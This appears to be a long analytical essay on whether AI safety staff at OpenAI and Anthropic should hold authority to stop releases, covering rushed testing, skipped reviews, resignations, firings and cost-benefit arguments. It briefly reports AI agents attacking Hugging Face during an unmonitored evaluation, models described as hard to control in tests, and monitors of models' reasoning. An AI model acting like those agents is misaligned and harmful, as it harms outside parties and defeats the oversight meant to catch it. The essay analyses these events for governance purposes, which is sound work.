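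The amount of time testers have does not show whether they have the authority to block a release, since a tester with only a week may hold a veto and one with six months may not. Authority is at issue when a developer releases a model without a required review or over reviewers' objections. But a veto may be of little use if nobody is willing to move the launch date, because its holder has to decide whether to use it before the evidence is available.

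### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The report relied on three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." They also said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

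A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

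The critics and the company agree that testing took a week, though not on whether that was enough, which makes the length of testing the best-supported figure in these reports. Many of the employees who disliked the process had still expected the model to pass.

Before that week, the team had also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. But this preparation did not give anyone more time to think about the results, and the team warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to analyse them. If a worrying score had come in on the sixth day, the group would have struggled to find out whether it reflected a danger or a badly designed test.

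The representative also said that in April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. This fallback plan is the best evidence that the testers still had some power despite the fixed date. The maintenance crews at the water company found it easier to stop a job when they had another way to finish it, and the plan gave OpenAI's leaders another way to launch on the same day. However, the reported plan covered only alarming results, not the unclear ones that a rushed test is more likely to produce.

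OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o, the *GPT-4o System Card*, on 8 August 2024, about three months after the model's launch. Under the rules printed with the report, OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. That was a hold point, but people were already using GPT-4o before outsiders could read the full report on whether it had passed. The delay doesn't show that the tests were late, since writing up results takes time, but any criticism of the report came too late to affect the launch.

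### Days where there had been months

Nine months after the Washington Post's story, the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further. Its eight sources, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, had "just days" for evaluations that would normally have taken several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the new pace "reckless". The Financial Times also found that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

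Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", Outsource Accelerator reported. In that reply he did not dispute the number of days, though he may have preferred to answer a more general question.

Many outlets repeated the story, but they were all summarising the Financial Times, so their articles amount to one piece of evidence. The story had eight sources, but it is unclear from the summaries how many of them worked at OpenAI or which models they had tested. Any outside testers among them would know only how long OpenAI gave outsiders. If the company tested a model for two months and gave outside testers access for only the last five days, those testers could truthfully say that they had five days.

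Former staff also said that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier "checkpoints", versions of a model saved during training, instead of the version it released. One former member of the technical staff called this "bad practice". A reviewer's approval covers the model they reviewed. If engineers keep training it afterwards, the released version passes the hold point without anyone having approved it. The later changes may be trivial, but whoever decides that is exercising the reviewer's authority.

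### How long is long enough

There is no agreed measure of how much testing an AI model needs. In a deposition played at the trial, former OpenAI director Helen Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, which leaves no clear-cut way to test them for safety (Lopatto, 2026). Toner thought the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Engineers can look up the pressure and hold time required to test a pressure vessel, but OpenAI's testers have no such table. It is therefore hard to prove either that a week was enough for GPT-4o or that it was reckless.

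Shorter testing may also be more reasonable than it sounds, because testers have better tools. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. The report describes research in general rather than safety testing, but a tester with the same agents could presumably do more in a week than the GPT-4o team could in 2024. A small update to a familiar model should also need less testing than GPT-4 did.

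This argument has limits. The agents still needed human help at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Some tests also depend on people who can't work much faster, such as a biologist checking whether a model's advice works in a laboratory. And someone may need twenty days to find a way round a model's safeguards, which is too late if the model went on sale on the eighth day.

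The length of testing becomes contentious when someone other than the testers has already chosen it. The lack of an agreed number of days would matter less if testers could decide for themselves when testing was finished, since they could take a week over a minor update and two months over a model that surprised them.

### The release in India

Microsoft's release in India is the clearest case of a skipped review. OpenAI and Microsoft established the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In an account prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft explained that the companies had defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in a product. The board examined detailed staff records of the risks found and what had been done about them. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

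In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them, and before the joint board had cleared it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

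Microsoft's account of its tests in India has changed. In a statement quoted by Semafor in 2023, it said it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". This could be true and still leave out what the company tested in 2022. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed after the New Yorker's investigation that the tests had involved GPT-4. That confirmation is stronger evidence than the interviews because the company had to contradict its earlier denial to give it.

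Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the release in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She wanted safety processes that people could trust others to follow. Musk's lawyers had called her, but under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI.

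Skipping a review can set a bad precedent even if the model turns out to be safe. A company is most tempted to skip the review when the model seems harmless, but without the review it is only guessing. If the guess is right, people learn that they can ignore the review board without consequences. They may then do the same with a more capable model, for which a wrong guess would do far more harm.

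The two companies had already chosen which models needed review. If their thresholds covered so many low-risk models that reviewing them all would waste the board's time, the companies could have openly raised the thresholds. The biosafety rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed in 2026 similarly let one committee member approve some lower-risk work. An exemption like that leaves the committee's authority intact, whereas Microsoft's test suggested that the board's approval was optional.

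Microsoft had the model, the search engine and the users, so it could go ahead without the board's approval. A hold point works only if people can't proceed without permission, or believe they will face consequences if they do. Microsoft's account of the board describes how a review works but not what happens when one of the partners releases a model without a review.

OpenAI's directors also had little chance to object. According to Madhyamam, the director Tasha McCauley learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The same article reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the deployment at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against it. Perhaps some staff gave the advice and assumed that Microsoft had followed it.

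### A warning about Bing and a claim about lawyers

OpenAI also seems to have failed to persuade Microsoft not to rush the wider launch of Bing's chatbot in early 2023. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's team had warned of the risks of launching too early with an unreleased version of GPT-4. *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* (IBTimes UK) reported that Microsoft launched anyway. The chatbot behaved erratically, and Microsoft then restricted its responses.

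Of these episodes, this one comes closest to a case of someone overruling a completed review. Microsoft has said that the joint board reviewed GPT-4, but its account doesn't include the board's conclusion. OpenAI's warning may have been separate advice that Microsoft was free to reject. None of these reports describes OpenAI's leadership approving one of the company's own launches after the SAG opposed it, though such a case could have gone unreported.

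*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati, in a deposition played at the trial, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the company's safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati was speaking under oath about her own conversation, which makes her a better source than an anonymous official. However, she runs a competing AI company, and her answer does not by itself establish that the model was released without a review.

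Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, probably referring to the same episode. When they asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about this, he said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case, and that he was assuming the lawyers would prove their facts. His testimony is therefore useful for judging what directors should tolerate, but it is not evidence that Altman skipped a review.

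If Murati is right, an executive could get a model past the safety board by saying that someone else had given permission. OpenAI could have prevented this by requiring the lawyers to send any exemption to the board in writing. At Jefferson Lab, staff similarly took a discussion of a fume hood for approval, though in that case by mistake.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. The company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking a precautionary approach (Fortune, 2026). Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that since January had required large AI companies to follow their own published safety frameworks.

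The Midas Project said that a High cybersecurity rating under the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the SAG, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

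The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He later co-signed the Not For Private Gain report, which mentions the dispute, so his criticism and the report's are not independent. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the breach was still only an allegation when the report came out in September.

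The dispute is about whether a hold point applied to this model, and OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, was also the one interpreting the rule. The case does not concern too little testing time or, on OpenAI's account, a skipped or overruled review. The SAG took part and agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so a veto for the group would probably have changed nothing. The Midas Project's complaint about timing seems the stronger part of its case, because OpenAI explained what the rule meant in the safety report that accompanied the model, when it already had a release to defend.

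### What changed in 2026

The main change is that breaking a published safety promise can now be illegal. When OpenAI rushed the tests for GPT-4o, it risked bad publicity. Under SB 53, a company that violates its own safety framework could be fined millions of dollars. This gives safety staff a better argument against skipping a review, but only if the framework clearly requires one.

The framework that OpenAI wrote for the law in May 2026 requires less of the company in some ways than its older Preparedness Framework. The campaign Not For Private Gain points out that the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the newer one it only "may solicit and obtain input". The campaign adds that the newer framework applies largely to models that OpenAI releases externally, while the older one also covers internal deployment. An outside tester who complained in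 2025 of having only days to test could find it hard to argue that the newer framework guarantees any time.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now halt the company's releases. It is not clear that this power would extend to a test like Microsoft's in India if the partner running it already had a copy of the model.

The committee's parent board has become slightly more independent. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director who does not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, calls this the bare minimum, since the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors serve on both boards. But Christiano's background in AI safety should at least help him question executives if they bring the board a model after a week of tests.

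OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum testing period. A fixed number of days would be too long for some updates and too short for a model with new abilities. OpenAI could instead wait to announce a launch date until its Safety Advisory Group had seen the test results, which would give the group time to ask for another test before a date was public.

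## What departing safety staff have said

Most people who have left OpenAI or Anthropic with a public complaint objected to the company's direction or to a shortage of resources. Hardly any describe a specific release they tried and failed to stop. The closest accounts concern narrower warnings about monitoring and security, which managers reportedly set aside to move quickly.

### Computing power and "shiny products"

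Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked to manage the risks of powerful AI models, until both left in May 2024. Leike wrote in public posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024).

He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to that share and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have caught up later, but it dissolved the team after its two leaders left.

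Computing power matters for stopping work because AI testers often need it to find a danger, whereas a deckhand can spot a frayed cable by looking. A team that can't run its experiments will seldom have the evidence to justify a delay, even if it has a veto. But the superalignment team mainly did long-term research, so Leike's complaint doesn't show that OpenAI's release tests were also short of computing power.

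Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left in October 2024, and the company closed his AGI Readiness team. In his farewell essay he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready, and that the world wasn't either. However, he gave other reasons for leaving, mainly that he wanted more independence and fewer constraints on what he could publish. He did not claim that anyone had overruled him on a release.

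### Objections to the race itself

In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees called for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, objected to releasing products first and fixing problems later. A hold point before release would address that objection, but Saunders was criticising a general attitude and did not name a specific launch. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

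The complaints of 2026 also vary. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February because the company was exploring advertising in ChatGPT. WSFL's *AI safety shake-up* reports her argument that advertising could give the company an incentive to influence users in ways nobody yet understands. Even a powerful safety officer would probably have had no say over the advertising, unless the grounds for stopping work included the company's business model.

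Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, and was not one of Anthropic's safety staff. In his statement, which Dalmacija Danas published in Croatian in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic understood them but was caught in a race because it believed nobody else would behave responsibly.

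Coxon also argued that a private company should not be taking such a gamble from its own chat channels. He was questioning the authority of the whole company, and did not ask for its testers to have more. According to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter piece by amuseonx that is hostile to him, he answered "No, not yet" when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners. He told the New York Times that leaving "was mostly a gradual emotional thing", in an interview republished in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Stop-work authority would have been little use to him, because he was not objecting to any one run or release.

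At least one current employee shares Coxon's worry. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Outsiders can learn very little from other departures. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, days before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain lists the timing among its warning signs but gives no reason for his decision. He could not have been reacting to the attack, and he may simply have found another job.

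### Warnings that managers set aside

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". WSFL reported that he found it difficult to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions. That could mean managers had rejected his advice, or that everyone in a busy workplace, including Sharma, had compromised a little.

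Former OpenAI employees have been more specific about security. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had warned top leaders and the board that outsiders could easily obtain the company's technology. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. By then, a senior executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, so the warnings may have been right but taken years to produce results.

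Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes closest to describing a lack of power to stop work, but it is indirect. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter from members of Congress, which cites reporting by The New York Times.

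OpenAI's admissions support the substance of the warning. It has acknowledged that the monitors that read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". In October, it said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The monitors available in the spring might have done worse, but the two employees might well have prevented the attack if they had been able to halt the tests until monitoring was in place. They could only advise, and the launch schedule took priority.

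Rosie Campbell also gave a specific account in court, but it concerned a review that Microsoft, a partner company, skipped for a release in India. In Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, another former safety employee, who is not named, called OpenAI's safety culture broken and wanted the industry to rely on experts from nuclear engineering and aviation.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team

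The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team tested whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

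Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether people spread across several teams are still one team, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Constantin argues that no single team now has a full view of the risks. Jain presumably does, since all the research leaders report to her, but she also has other work. The preparedness team's published role was to test and report, so the change did not remove a power to stop releases. It could still weaken the advice, for instance if a model's hacking skill and its ability to improve itself were each tolerable alone but dangerous together.

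OpenAI had changed the team's leadership before. In July 2024, it moved Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness, to a job focused on AI reasoning, though it told CNBC that he would still work on safety, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation examining it.

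*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article that carries a Wall Street Journal story, describes how OpenAI looked for the source of a leak after a news site reported on 1 September that its Astra model revealed less of its reasoning. The company suspected three of its researchers of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later, the company called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

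OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the firings.

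The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Korbak says it told him that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, so it's unclear what it objected to.

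Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which of these accounts is right. The researchers are defending their reputations, and OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the designs it wants to protect. But it could still have given each of them a written explanation, which they say they never received. OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he also denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

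None of the three says that OpenAI fired them for trying to stop a release. Balesni and others had argued inside the company that AI developers should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. The disagreement was about aims, but it could affect later decisions to stop, because testers who can't follow a model's reasoning will find it harder to show that something is wrong.

The dismissals may also discourage other staff, even if OpenAI was right to make them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules about such contacts. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the company signed a new agreement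 with METR in November.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wrote as individual members, and Congress as a body has not questioned the company about the dismissals. They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information. They also asked it to keep its pause in place until it had independent oversight, although OpenAI had announced six days earlier that training had resumed.

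### Employees who have stayed

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees who had not resigned no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills cited more than two dozen sources, some of whom said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were.

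An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and cited a pretraining delay, probably the one Dario Amodei announced six days later. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report names none of the employees and includes no executive's response to the charge about profits.

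These employees were predicting what executives would do, so their fears are not evidence that anyone has overruled a tester. OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against their prediction. But people who believed they could stop a dangerous release themselves would have less reason to fear executives' decisions.

The sources also described a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason for any stop-work authority to cover internal use as well as public releases.

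### How far to trust the people who leave

People who resign in public are not typical of safety staff. Testers who win an argument over a launch have little reason to leave, and those who lose may leave quietly. Public complaints therefore can't show how often leadership rejects advice to wait. The Axios sources include current staff, which partly corrects for this, but employees who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't.

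Some departing staff also have interests of their own. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement had been working with Coxon. It cited two people who knew of the arrangement and an email in which the firm tried to book him an interview on 9 September. That day, Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing, and he answered "Not at all". If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was false or at least misleading.

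He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), from the partisan site RedState, treats the two denials as the same, but an email sent the day after the post doesn't contradict the narrower one. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the investigation did not show he had invented his warnings. The investigation is a reason to be careful about his account of the campaign, but it has little bearing on what he said about Anthropic, especially since Hubinger agreed with him.

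Coxon's finances don't clearly favour one side either. He left before his Anthropic shares vested, and he still owns shares in OpenAI. He could gain if his criticism hurt Anthropic, but he accused OpenAI as well.

Money and contracts more often encourage silence. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it. That month, Vox reported that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and Altman replied that the company had never taken any back. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could illegally penalise people who raised concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had already voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff and that its policy protected reports to government (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff*,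 2024).

The silence of people who left OpenAI before that change is therefore weak evidence that they were content. People who left later are freer to criticise the company, but they must still keep its secrets, and those who own shares could lose money if they damage the company.

Confidentiality probably also affects which complaints reach the public. A former researcher is free to say that AI could kill everyone, but describing how an unreleased model failed a particular test could bring a lawsuit. This may be one reason so many public statements are general, so the lack of detailed stories about overruled testers doesn't show that such cases are rare. California's whistleblower law may help people report dangers to the authorities, but outsiders may never see those reports.

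### Resigning instead of stopping work

Resignation is closer to the right to refuse than to stop-work authority. The person who leaves no longer takes part, but colleagues can continue the training run or launch immediately. Someone who resigns also gives up far more than someone who refuses one task, and can do it only once, whereas an offshore worker who halts a lift can be back at work the next morning and halt another.

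Resigning from an AI company has an influence that refusing work on an offshore platform lacks, because AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objecting inside a company, and sometimes quitting publicly, works partly because companies are scared of losing the talent they need. He adds that many people in these companies want to do the right thing, so criticism can persuade them.

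Events after Coxon's resignation give this some support. AI workers urged their executives to pause, and Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman quickly agreed. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed both companies, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development that summer. Coxon may have hastened a change already under way. Neither company has said it halted a run or held back a model because he left.

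A company also loses a critic with each resignation. If the most worried testers leave, those who remain may find it easier to approve the next release. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, she encouraged staff who stay to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition wants to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments.

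A credible threat by many researchers to leave could give executives a strong reason to delay a launch, and unlike a resignation, it keeps the critics inside the company. But organising colleagues takes time, so such a threat suits a long policy dispute better than a fault that one tester finds the night before a release.

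## Arguments for and against giving AI safety staff stop-work authority

The case for letting AI safety staff stop work has four premises. People who test a model usually see danger first. People who have to ship it have a conflict of interest. A halt does little damage and the company can reverse it, whereas the harm from the model might be enormous and permanent. Finally, a halt prevents that harm. If all four are true, there seems to be little reason to make testers ask permission, but each premise faces a serious objection.

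### Whether testers see the danger first

Testers spend their days trying to make a model misbehave, so they should notice problems before an executive who reads a summary. But the problems they notice are rarely obvious, and the evidence may be a score slightly higher than last month's or a passage of the model's reasoning that two colleagues interpret differently. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, and that the risks are inherently hard to assess. A tester could seldom show imminent danger, which is the test used offshore. Executives could therefore object that a halt would put one person's disputed judgement above everyone else's.

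However, the same uncertainty affects the decision to continue. If testers can't tell whether a score reflects a real danger, executives probably can't either.

A company could also let staff halt a run on grounds that don't require anyone to predict harm, such as the monitoring software being off or the model having connected to a computer outside its test environment. Colleagues can check such facts in minutes. This rule would have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. It would not help a tester who is only uneasy about a transcript, even if the unease later proved justified.

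### Who would pay for the harm

Executives answer to customers and investors who are waiting for the next model. Amodei (2026), who heads one of the competing companies, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. The conflict of interest can exist even when everyone is honest, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

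Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A delay would remove the risk but cost the company $100 million. The expected loss to society is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, so society should prefer the delay.

Now suppose the company would bear only 5% of the harm, perhaps because most victims could not trace their losses to its model. A disaster would cost it $500 million, so a 2% chance of one is an expected loss of $10 million. An executive who considered only the company's finances would launch rather than spend $100 million to avoid that expected loss.

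With these costs, society benefits from waiting if the chance of disaster is above 1%, but the company benefits only if it is above 20%. If the chance is between 1% and 20%, a tester who cares about the public and an executive who cares about the company could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether to launch it.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the delay removed only half the risk, it would save society $100 million, the same amount it cost the company. The calculation also leaves out what customers lose while they wait.

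One objection is that courts could fix the conflict of interest by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In this example, though, the company would have to pay for more than half of the harm before waiting made financial sense. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but doesn't think it is enough to ensure safety, and thezvi agrees with him.

Testers have interests too. Those who own shares in the company may lose money if a launch is delayed. Testers also risk blame for a disaster they failed to prevent but get little credit for a useful product that reached customers on time, which could make them too cautious. Such caution matters more if stopping work is expensive.

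### How much a halt costs

The main reason to stop when in doubt is that a stop is easier to reverse than some of the harms it could prevent. A company can often restart a test run the same afternoon, and it can usually release in March a model that it held back in February, but it can't recall an open model's weights after release or undo a death.

But AI companies think long halts put them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) describes the "real competitive cost" of the company's September pause, and Amodei made a similar point about Anthropic's six-week delay. Delays can also hurt people outside the companies. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to bring such cures sooner. One postponed launch probably wouldn't delay a cure by much, but a long series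 of them might.

Staff who don't bear these costs might stop work too often. If any one of several hundred testers could block a launch, the most anxious one would effectively decide. The surveys and experiments on speaking up suggest that silence is the more common problem, though a company that rewarded staff for objecting might get different results.

Some false alarms are also worth paying for. In the invented example, 100 delays would cost $10 billion, as much as one disaster, so society would break even if 99 of them were unnecessary and one prevented a disaster. No company would tolerate that many false alarms, and the figure depends on the harm being very large. Still, the example shows that a needless halt is weak evidence that the tester was wrong to call it.

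Short halts would be more practical. If a second qualified person had to decide within a day whether work could resume, a false alarm would delay work by a day at most. The tester could still stop work immediately but could not single-handedly hold up a launch for months. A day's delay matters little to most test runs, so the case for letting safety staff halt them is stronger than the case for letting staff delay a release indefinitely.

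### Whether a halt prevents the harm

Holding back a model that could help someone build a weapon may achieve very little if a rival sells an equally capable one a week later. This worry is realistic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If, in the invented example, there were an 80% chance of a rival causing the same harm anyway, the delay would prevent only a fifth of society's expected loss, or $40 million, and would not be worth its $100 million cost.

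This objection applies mainly to harms that depend on whether a capability is publicly available. It is much weaker when a model causes damage during its developer's own tests. If OpenAI had stopped its cyber evaluation in June 2026, a rival's agents probably would not have attacked Hugging Face instead.

Another objection is that blocking a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. WPXI reports that METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. An unreleased model could therefore help build a more capable successor, and testers would face the same problem again with a more dangerous model.

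One reply is to let staff stop training and internal use as well. The rule would need an exception for safety researchers, who might still need to run the model. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait for new frontier models has such an exception.

A delay makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time to fix the problem. Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A tester with stop-work authority could halt a run but could not reassign 100 people, so preventing the harm would still require executives' help.

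### Formal and real authority

Advisers without the power to stop work sometimes get their way, and people with a veto sometimes approve everything they are sent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends largely on who has better information.

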